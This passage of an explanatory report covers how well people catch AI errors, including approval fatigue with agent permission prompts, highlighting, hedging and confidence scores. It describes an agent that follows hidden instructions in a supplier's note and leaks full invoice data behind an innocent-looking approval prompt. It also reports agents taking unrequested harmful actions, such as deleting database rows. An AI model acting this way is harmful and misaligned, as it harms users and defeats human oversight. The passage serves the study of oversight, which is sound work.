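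Fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. If the command appeared after a set amount of time, the testers who clicked fastest would have answered the most prompts before seeing it, and they may have been careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the command.

The early rate is arguably the worse result, because about five in six testers approved the command before they had seen many prompts in that session. Shorter sessions would therefore not have helped most of them. They may have already formed the habit of approving prompts in earlier work.

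However, the testers weren't working on their own projects. Some may have recognised the danger and clicked "approve" anyway, because they had nothing to lose in a test environment. They also knew somebody was evaluating them, though they didn't know on what, and this probably made them more careful. It is hard to tell which effect was larger.

Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product that lets Claude work longer without stopping. The company chose the commands, and its article doesn't list them, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The article doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands either.

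There is also some evidence that people let harmful actions through on real projects, when the data is their own. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower, because these sessions had already been flagged.

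*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent experiment in which reviewers were more careful. Eighty unpaid volunteers each received twelve requests from an agent working with email, cloud documents or purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, and volunteers who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of those, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's study.

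They had several advantages over the testers. Reviewing was their only job, every second request was unsafe, and they could stop after twelve. Someone who answers prompts while doing other work would probably do worse.

### Repetition and rarity

Psychologists and security researchers studied similar lapses long before coding agents existed. One cause is habituation, a weaker response to something a person has seen many times. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, a 2018 study, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues asked 102 students to install and rank three apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be able to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that could, for example, delete their photos or charge their credit card.

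At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, they rejected 55% if the warning always looked the same and 76% if its appearance kept changing. More than a third of the warnings listed a risky permission, so the drop can't be explained by risky permissions being rare. The students' caution partly recovered after a day without warnings, which suggests that a break would help someone who has been approving commands all afternoon.

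A second problem is that dangerous commands are rare. In vigilance experiments, people watching for occasional signals over a long period tend to miss more of them as time passes and when the signals are rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments are brief, whereas a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. A permission prompt also stays in view until the user answers, so searching medical images is the closer comparison.

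Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping pictures of objects, much as an airport screener looks for a knife in a bag. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They were also much quicker to decide that an image contained no tool when tools were rare.

Even experienced reviewers miss more when what they are looking for is rare. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30% of cancers during routine screening, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

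When targets are rare, people mainly become less willing to report them, rather than less able to see them, according to the review of earlier work in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). A user answering a permission prompt might notice something odd about a command but assume it is fine because the last two hundred were.

The comparison has limits. Several of the studies that Caruso and colleagues discuss found a weaker effect, or none, when people weren't told after each answer whether they had been right, and permission prompts rarely provide that feedback. Testers also missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, compared with 30% in the tool search. Unlike the people in the laboratory, many of the testers probably weren't looking for anything.

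*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that many misses in searches for rare targets happen because people answer too fast, and that people miss far fewer when they can correct their last answer. A user who approves a command usually can't do this, because the command runs immediately. A few seconds' delay before an irreversible action, with a button to cancel it, might therefore let users catch some mistakes, but it would not help those who never read the prompt.

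### Why plans may get a closer reading

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, thirteen times the rate for single prompts, but this isn't a detection rate either. To reject a plan, they choose "No, keep planning" and tell Claude what to change, so someone who likes a plan but wants one more test may count as rejecting it. People also often turn on plan mode themselves, perhaps for the work they care most about. A fair comparison would require planting a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many people object, but Anthropic planted only single commands in its study.

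There are still good reasons to expect people to read a plan more closely. A plan usually comes once per task, so people have less chance to get used to it, and it is easier to judge. If Priya reads "email the report to all twelve distributors", she may remember that one of them has just signed with a competitor. A programmer who sees the command "python3 setup.py" learns very little, because it looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. In 31 of the incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effects clear.

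Reading a plan is also a better use of time, since an early correction can save hours of misdirected work. Checking single commands catches little if nearly all of them are safe. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16 seconds to answer a conventional prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who spends that long on each will spend about four and a half hours answering prompts for every dangerous one. At a detection rate of 45%, that becomes about ten hours for every dangerous prompt caught. The time is well spent if the command would have wiped a customer database, but it is easy to see why people stop reading.

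Approving a good plan doesn't make the later steps safe. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A plan to do this would deserve approval. But partway through, the agent reads a supplier's note containing hidden instructions and copies the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the prompt looks wrong.

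The researchers tested whether more information would help, with 20 people in each group:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
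| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version would include a statement that the attachment was built from the full invoice data. The groups were too small to establish that this statement is better than the plain log, but the gain from the first row to the last is large. The time spent answering a hundred prompts a day would also rise from 27 minutes to 55, so more informative prompts could worsen approval fatigue unless the software also shows fewer prompts.

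### Fewer prompts by default

From 14 August 2026, Anthropic replaced most permission prompts with automated checks by default in new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October it began extending this default to most Claude apps on the same plans, and its documentation now lists it as the starting mode for interactive coding sessions on every plan. Users can switch back to manual approval, and Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

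The published figures all come from Claude Code, so they support the change less strongly in the other apps. A request to email 400 customers is much easier to understand than a shell command, so office workers might refuse a bad request more often than the testers did. But they could also get used to clicking "approve" just as quickly.

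## Whether professionals improve the drafts they review

A professional reviewing a draft can rewrite any part of it, whereas someone answering a permission prompt can usually only allow or refuse the action. The professional's changes may make the draft better or worse. Counting the errors they catch doesn't show whether the draft improved, partly because they may also spoil parts that were right, and partly because a report can be free of errors and still be badly argued.

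### Two comparisons

An employer needs to know whether the reviewed work is better than the AI's unedited draft, and whether it is better than what the same person would have produced without AI. A review that doesn't improve the draft adds nothing. If the reviewed work is no better than the person's own would have been, the only possible benefit of using the draft is saved time.

Take the reviewer from the first section, who catches 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct items. Suppose that this person gets 50 items in 1,000 wrong when working alone. The results depend on how good the draft is:

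| Wrong in the AI's draft | Wrong when the person works alone | Wrong after review | Better than the draft? | Better than the person alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 58 | Yes | No |
| 50 | 50 | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 50 | 27.6 | No | Yes |

The reviewer would have made fewer mistakes by starting from scratch than by reviewing the worst draft, and would have done better to send the best draft unchanged. Review works better than both alternatives only in the middle row, where the person and the model are about equally good.

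### Stronger models, same finished work

The largest experiment to make both comparisons on office work is reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025). More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as evaluating vendor contracts and analysing test results. Merali, an economist at Yale, randomly assigned each of them either no AI or one of 13 models, ranging from Llama 2 (2023) to GPT-5 (2025).

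Professionals with over five years' experience in the same field graded the work from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for a task and another $15 if the grade was 5 or higher. For tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also had the graders grade what the models produced without a participant's help.

| Who did the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.52 |
| Weaker models alone | about 3.3 to 3.7 |
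| Strongest models alone | about 5 to 6 |
| People with any of the models | about 4.3 |

People using a weaker model did better than both the model alone and people without AI. People using one of the strongest models also did better than people without AI, but much worse than the model alone. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised the model's own grade by 0.51 points, but had no detectable effect on the work people did with it.

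The experiment can't rule out a small improvement in the joint work. The 167 pieces of work from AI users are consistent with a rise of up to about 0.27 points for each tenfold increase, which is still only about half the models' own gain. The grades for the models alone are also rough, since they come from 109 answers by 11 models, or about ten each.

According to Merali, people finished tasks about 8% faster for each year of progress in AI models. This estimate includes people without AI, whom Merali treated as having a model from November 2022, so part of the trend may come from having any AI at all. Among AI users alone, the link between a model's computing power and the time taken was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

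### Did editing make good drafts worse?

Merali's explanation is that people can improve a draft only when it is slightly better than their own work. When the draft is far better, their edits lower it towards their own standard. Merali also suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough. Stopping at an average of 4.3 is odd, though, because a 5 would have doubled their pay. Perhaps they couldn't tell which version the graders would prefer.

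Participants in the experiment wrote their own prompts and used as much of the model's answers as they liked, while the models working alone received the task itself. Some of the lost quality may therefore come from poor prompts or from people who hardly used the model, so the experiment doesn't show that editing caused the loss.

If participants knew the payment rules, some may also have rewritten good answers just to make them look like their own. Merali didn't pay for work graded 0 or 1, grades that usually meant someone had ignored the instructions or appeared to have used a bot.

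In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), people made an average of about 300 small edits per scientific abstract. The AI-written abstracts became more concise but scored worse on one measure of sentence style, and no other measure changed significantly. Editors improved weak passages most and strong ones little, so the editing seems to have wasted effort more than it did serious damage.

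People also tend to edit good prose less. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that authors changed AI-written abstracts much less than human-written ones, mainly because the AI-written ones were easier to read. That makes it less likely that Merali's participants spoiled excellent drafts by rewriting them heavily.

The flat result doesn't hold for every kind of work. In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators one of 13 models or none. Their grades rose with stronger models, by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power. One possible reason is that translators can compare each sentence with the original and see that the model's version is good, whereas a strategy memo has no original.

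### When people did better without AI

An earlier experiment made the second comparison famous. In 2023, researchers gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results, did not appear in a journal until March 2026, so the results are older than the publication date.

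On a set of 18 product and marketing tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those without it, according to Business Data Solutions' summary, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026).

The researchers designed another task to be too hard for the model. Consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes to solve a business problem. Without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had GPT-4, one of which also had a short introduction to writing prompts.

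*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, reports that consultants who kept more of GPT-4's text on the difficult task tended to do worse than those who questioned and changed it. This doesn't prove that editing helped, because the better consultants may have been more willing to change the text. But it shows why "edit less" would be bad general advice. Merali's participants might have gained by leaving the strongest models' answers alone, while these consultants had good reason to distrust GPT-4's. Even experienced professionals often failed to see when the model was likely to mislead them.

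AI can also hinder people who are looking for errors. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to rerun the analysis behind a published social science paper, look for mistakes in its code and propose further tests. Some teams had no AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the paper or code themselves.

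| | No AI | With ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as teams that used ChatGPT freely. A major error is one that could affect the paper's conclusions, such as a mistake in how the code defines a key variable. The difference in minor errors found could easily be due to chance. Teams using ChatGPT took an average of 93 minutes to reproduce the results, compared with 82 minutes for teams without AI.

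The evidence on major errors is weaker than the averages suggest. The number found varied widely between teams, so a few very successful teams may account for much of the gap. Teams with ChatGPT missed only about 4 percentage points more of the known errors than teams without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

If the gap is real, one cause may be that teams with ChatGPT felt less responsible for the search, a possibility Brodeur and colleagues raise. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o between February and November 2024. Current models would probably find many more errors, so the table is a poor guide to what a team could do with AI today. Teams could still pay less attention when using a better model, but this would matter less if the model found the errors itself.

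### The same mistake from a colleague or an AI

People may also treat a mistake differently depending on who they think made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this by asking 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of schoolwork already marked 5 out of 10. They told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI system.

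The mark of 5 was always wrong. It was too harsh in one version, where the student got four of five answers right and deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where the student got one right and deserved 2. The teachers had a list showing which of the student's answers were correct, and they only had to work out the fair mark and enter it.

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when it was labelled as the AI's than when it was labelled as a colleague's. The remaining gap between their mark and the fair one was 22% larger with the AI label. The label made no detectable difference to how they corrected the lenient mark.

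The effect was small in absolute terms. Teachers who reviewed a harsh mark labelled as a colleague's ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.6 points when the harsh mark was labelled as an AI's. The 22% is somewhat larger than these averages imply because the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers. Under either label, the teachers' marks were much closer to the fair mark than the original, which was three points off, so their review passed the first comparison. The second comparison remains untested because every teacher saw a suggested mark.

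Goulas and colleagues think that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because it seemed competent. This is doubtful, because on average the teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, even when it was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing their mark, so the ratings may partly be a justification for that mark.

The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. This fits the earlier finding that people who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong figures.

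The researchers chose the marks themselves, so these results did not depend on any model's ability. A better model would make fewer such mistakes, but reviewers might still be slower to correct the rest. Offices that use software to score job applicants or suppliers should probably take special care with low scores, since the person who loses out may never learn that the score was wrong.

### Counting the same evidence twice

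Radiologists in another experiment gained nothing on average from an AI's help, even though they didn't defer to it too much overall. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the chance that each of several conditions was present. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, not a language model. On its own, it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when both were compared with the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

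The radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI's. This helped when the AI was confident and hurt when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The radiologists took about 4% longer with AI. Most would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI's answers.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight relative to their own judgement and wrongly treated it as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had looked at.

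For example, suppose half of the patients in a group have a disease. A radiologist sees a shadow that is twice as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, so the odds become 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. The AI also estimates 67%. If the AI used separate evidence, the radiologist should multiply the two ratios and get odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the AI responded to the same shadow, the chance is still 67%, and a radiologist who raises it to 80% has counted the shadow twice.

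Giving the AI too little weight only loses some of its benefit, but counting evidence twice can leave the radiologist less accurate than before. The same could happen if Priya checks the claim that northern sales rose 12% against the memory of a colleague who, like the AI, got the number from the sales director's email.

### What the reviewer knows and the model doesn't

The radiologists' assessments were 4% closer to the specialists' opinion when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. It included vital signs, lab results and the referring doctor's notes. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how accurate an ideal combination of radiologist and AI would be. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, the AI alone scored 0.85 and the ideal combination 0.88. Working together could have improved accuracy slightly, but the radiologists didn't achieve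 that gain.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than that when the person was better than the AI at the task, and worse when the AI was better. A person who is good at a task can probably also tell when the AI has got it wrong, so their detection rate may be well above the 60% in the first table.

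Results in health care are similar. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes Liu and colleagues' review of 52 studies, in which AI generally helped clinicians, but the two together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. In a randomised trial of screening cancer patients for research studies, people working with AI were only as accurate as people reading the charts by hand but much faster, which a hospital could reasonably count as a success.

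The most useful fact Priya can add to the paragraph on northern sales is that the region's largest customer is leaving in January. The model did not have the customer's email. She is less likely to improve the paragraph by rewriting sentences that already read well. She would do well to start with what she knows from customers and colleagues, and to change the wording only where she can say what is wrong with it. None of these experiments tested that advice directly.

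Careful review will become more expensive to encourage as models improve. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Wharton professor Gérard Cachon points out that employees put in less effort when they expect to find no errors.

If an employee values the effort of checking an item at €1 and catches 60% of errors, and the employer pays a bonus for each error caught, the bonus must be about €17 to make checking worthwhile when 10% of items are wrong, and about €167 when 1% are wrong. Moehring suggests automating the decisions on which the AI is highly confident and having people concentrate on the harder ones. This would save a lot of checking but let through any mistake that the AI was confident about.

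## Highlighting and warnings that direct the reviewer to likely errors

Reviewers can concentrate on the doubtful items in a draft only if something shows them which ones they are. Software can flag a doubtful figure by colouring it, giving it a confidence score or adding a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but".

Suppose a model has extracted 1,000 figures and 50 are wrong. Checking them all would take over 13 hours at the 48 seconds per figure that Beck and colleagues measured. A reviewer with 70 minutes could check about 88 figures, and if those were chosen at random, four or five would be wrong. Software that highlights 80% of the wrong figures and 5% of the right ones would also give the reviewer about 88 to check, and 40 of those would be wrong.

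The marks become less useful as the model improves. If only 10 figures in 1,000 are wrong, the same highlighter marks eight of them along with about 50 correct ones. About six in seven marks are then false alarms, and the reviewer may start to ignore them.

### Marking doubtful numbers

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people chose delivery vehicles. In the first, 90 American online workers compared pairs of SUVs and picked the one with more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly gave each worker either an ordinary search engine or a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences without citing sources.

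The GPT-3.5 tool cut the average time per choice from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. Accuracy on the first four choices was similar, at 92% with the search engine and 95% with the tool. On the fifth, the tool often gave the wrong cargo space for the Toyota 4Runner because it mixed up the figures for seats up and seats folded down. On that choice, 47% of people using the tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of people using the search engine.

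Even the 47% figure overstates how well users caught the tool's errors. The tool's answer depended on how people worded the question, and 24 of its 51 users happened to get the right numbers and chose correctly. The other 27 got wrong numbers and all chose the wrong vehicle, so none of them caught the error.

The second experiment tested whether colour would help. The researchers used GPT-3, which showed the probability it had given each piece of text, and marked a measurement in red if its probability was 50% or less. One group also saw the other measurements in green. The 120 participants made three choices, and the tool again tended to be wrong on the last one.

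| What participants saw | Correct on the last choice |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

Highlighting at least doubled accuracy, mainly because people who saw red highlighting asked the tool again. The difference between the two groups that saw highlighting is too small to draw much from. Highlighting had no clear effect on how people rated the tool.

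The conditions were unusually favourable, though, because the researchers had given the model the true measurements for every question except the first one about the last pair. Anyone who asked again could therefore get the right answer. In an office, asking again may just produce the same mistake.

A model can also give a false number a high probability. If its only source is the sales director's email guessing 12%, it will probably write 12% with high confidence, and Priya will see no red highlighting. Even with accurate warnings and an easy way to check, more than 40% of the people who had highlighting chose the wrong vehicle.

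### Coloured passages in business text

Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested highlighting on a more typical office task (*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, MIT Sloan Management Review). The participants were 140 Accenture research professionals, according to a commentary by the firm's chief responsible AI officer (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*). They had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, starting from ChatGPT's text.

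Orange indicated statements that might be false. A blue list under the text showed anything in the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. Purple indicated terms that matched the prompt and other sources, and so were probably right. The researchers randomly assigned people to see all three colours, only orange and blue, or none.

| Highlighting | Omissions found | Time, compared with no highlighting |
|---|---|---|
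| None | 17% | |
| Orange and blue | 54% | No significant difference |
| Orange, blue and purple | 48% | 43% longer on the first summary, 61% on the second |

People without highlighting also missed more errors than those with it, by 31% on the first summary and 10% on the second. The article doesn't give the underlying rates, so it isn't clear how many errors the groups with highlighting still missed.

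The result for omissions is the most encouraging, because omissions are so hard to find by reading. The blue list gave people a specific item to look for, as the list of facts did in Fox and colleagues' checks of medical notes. But it covered only what was in the prompt. If Priya didn't mention the region's largest customer in her request, the list wouldn't show that the customer is leaving.

The purple highlighting seems not to have helped. The group that saw it found no more omissions than the group that didn't, and it gave people more to look at without showing them where a problem might be. A company designing such a tool should probably highlight only what needs attention.

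The tool was hypothetical, and people helped algorithms prepare its highlighting. Fully automatic highlights might be less accurate, though accuracy may matter less than expected. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators correct machine translations with no highlights, automatic highlights or highlights based on other translators' corrections. The differences between human-made and automatic highlights were modest, and neither made translators consistently faster. Of the translators who had highlights, two thirds worked more slowly with them on biomedical texts, and two thirds worked faster with them on social media posts.

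Highlighting may also stop helping once it is no longer on the screen. All three groups at Accenture gave nearly the same answer when asked whether they were now more aware of the kinds of error to look for.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Software can also express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 American online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

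| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with an impersonal hedge | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with a first-person hedge | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 74.2% |

First-person hedges clearly helped, while the gain from impersonal ones could be due to chance. People without AI did best, as expected given how often the AI was wrong. First-person hedges also lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale.

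The hedges appeared in both right and wrong answers. Impersonal hedges raised participants' accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong but lowered it by about 12 when the AI was right. First-person hedges raised accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 3 when it was right.

On these rough figures, randomly placed hedges would do more harm than good if the AI were wrong less than 26% of the time (for first-person hedges) or 43% of the time (for impersonal ones). Most office tools are presumably wrong less often than that, so a supplier that puts "I'm not sure" before every answer could make its users less accurate. Hedging mainly the wrong answers should help them.

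### Errors that the highlighter misses

Highlighting can also draw attention away from everything it leaves unmarked. Let *h* be the share of errors that the highlighter marks, *m* the detection rate for marked errors and *u* the detection rate for unmarked ones. The total detection rate is

*hm* + (1 − *h*)*u*

Take a reviewer who catches 60 errors in 100 without help, and a highlighter that marks 80 of them. The other numbers are invented to show how the total can rise or fall:

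| How the reviewer responds | Marked errors caught | Unmarked errors caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the marks and reads the rest as before | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84 |
| Checks the marks and skims the rest | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 74 |
| Dismisses many marks as false alarms and skims the rest | 56 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 58 |

The third reviewer would have done slightly better without a highlighter. The second catches more errors than before, but the result could still be worse if the unmarked errors are the expensive ones. For example, a highlighter might well mark altered digits but not a misapplied rule.

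There is little evidence on how much people neglect unmarked errors. The MIT and Accenture researchers planted some, but their article doesn't give a separate result for them. Spatharioti and colleagues didn't report one either.

The 2024 experiment on hedges comes closest to testing whether warnings on some answers make people careless about the others. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, participants got 43.6% of answers right in the first-person group and 32.8% in the impersonal group, compared with 33.0% when no answers had hedges. So there is no sign that the hedges made people careless. But because the hedges were random, participants had no good reason to trust an answer without one. A highlighter that catches 80% of errors would give reviewers a much better reason to trust the text it doesn't highlight.

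Marks that make an answer look well supported are more clearly a risk. *HoT* (2025) tested a method in which a model highlights key facts in a question and the parts of its answer that rely on them. Sixty-three students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, with or without these highlights.

| | With highlights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
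| Right answers that students accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that students rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. At these rates, highlights would reduce the number of right answers that people reject from 191 to 140, but raise the number of wrong answers they accept from 28 to 45. People would make fewer mistakes in total and finish sooner, which could suit a low-stakes task but would not suit checking drug doses, where accepting a wrong answer could harm a patient.

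*Is That Clear?* (2026) found a similar effect without colours. When the AI had asked participants clarifying questions, they reported 23% of the planted errors next to a point it had asked about, compared with 37% of the planted errors elsewhere. Perhaps they assumed their answers had already resolved those points.

Highlighting can save time without any measured loss of accuracy, at least when the AI's work is good. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 law students questions about three legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. For some students, the software shaded the words that had most influenced an AI's one-sentence summary. Students who had only the shading finished in under 16 minutes on average, compared with over 22 for those without AI, and answered about as many questions correctly. The summary alone made no difference.

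However, the researchers used only complaints whose AI summaries two lawyers had judged good enough to publish. The experiment therefore can't show whether students would have noticed if the AI had misunderstood a complaint and shaded the wrong words.

### Confidence scores in accounting software

Some accounting software gives each of its suggestions a confidence score, so researchers can study how people use these scores at work. Choi and Xie (2025) studied such software in *Human + AI in Accounting*, using hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms.

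Experienced accountants stepped in more often when the score was low. Junior staff were more likely to accept the AI's output even when the software had flagged it as uncertain, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. They may also underuse good suggestions, Choi and Xie say in a passage quoted by CFO Dive.

Experience probably matters because a low score only shows where to look. A junior bookkeeper who sees a low score on a payment to a van dealer still has to work out whether the firm leased or bought the van. Similarly, a red mark on an emissions figure would have been of limited use to participants who didn't know the reporting rules.

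Choi and Xie also found that accountants tended to follow the AI's suggestions for uncertain transactions, a tendency that MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* describes as a concern. Both findings can be true if experienced accountants intervene more often than junior ones but still not very often.

This is useful evidence from real work, but it isn't an experiment. Firms chose whether to use the software, and experienced accountants may handle different clients. How often they step in doesn't show what share of errors they catch.

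Confidence scores can also become less reliable over time. Accounting Today's *AI in accounting* describes a cash flow tool that scores tens of thousands of transactions so that staff can check the low-scoring ones more closely. If they leave an entry unchanged, the tool gives similar entries higher scores in future. This works well when the entry is right, but if a tired reviewer misses an error, the tool may score the same mistake higher, and the next reviewer will have less reason to check it. A firm could guard against this by also checking a random sample of high-scoring entries.

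### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. The simplest version has them give their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs in *To trust or to think* (2021) and found that they reduced overreliance more than just explaining the AI's answer did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

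People who dislike a check may try to get around it, for instance by typing any answer just to see the AI's. Someone who answers properly forms an opinion without the AI's influence, so they know to look further if the AI's answer differs from theirs. Unlike a red mark, this disagreement can alert them even when the model is confident and wrong.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer can add considerable time. In the 2024 medical experiment, people without AI took an average of 1.6 minutes per question, and people who saw unhedged AI answers took 2.1. Answering alone and then again with the AI could take up to 3.7 minutes. For a summary of a forty-page contract, answering first would mean reading the whole contract.

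Cognitive forcing therefore suits short judgements with serious consequences. For example, a contract manager could work out the last day for giving notice before the software shows its date. If the manager counts business days and the software counted calendar days, the dates will differ and the manager will probably reread the clause. If neither calculation uses the definition on page 3, the dates will match but both will be wrong.
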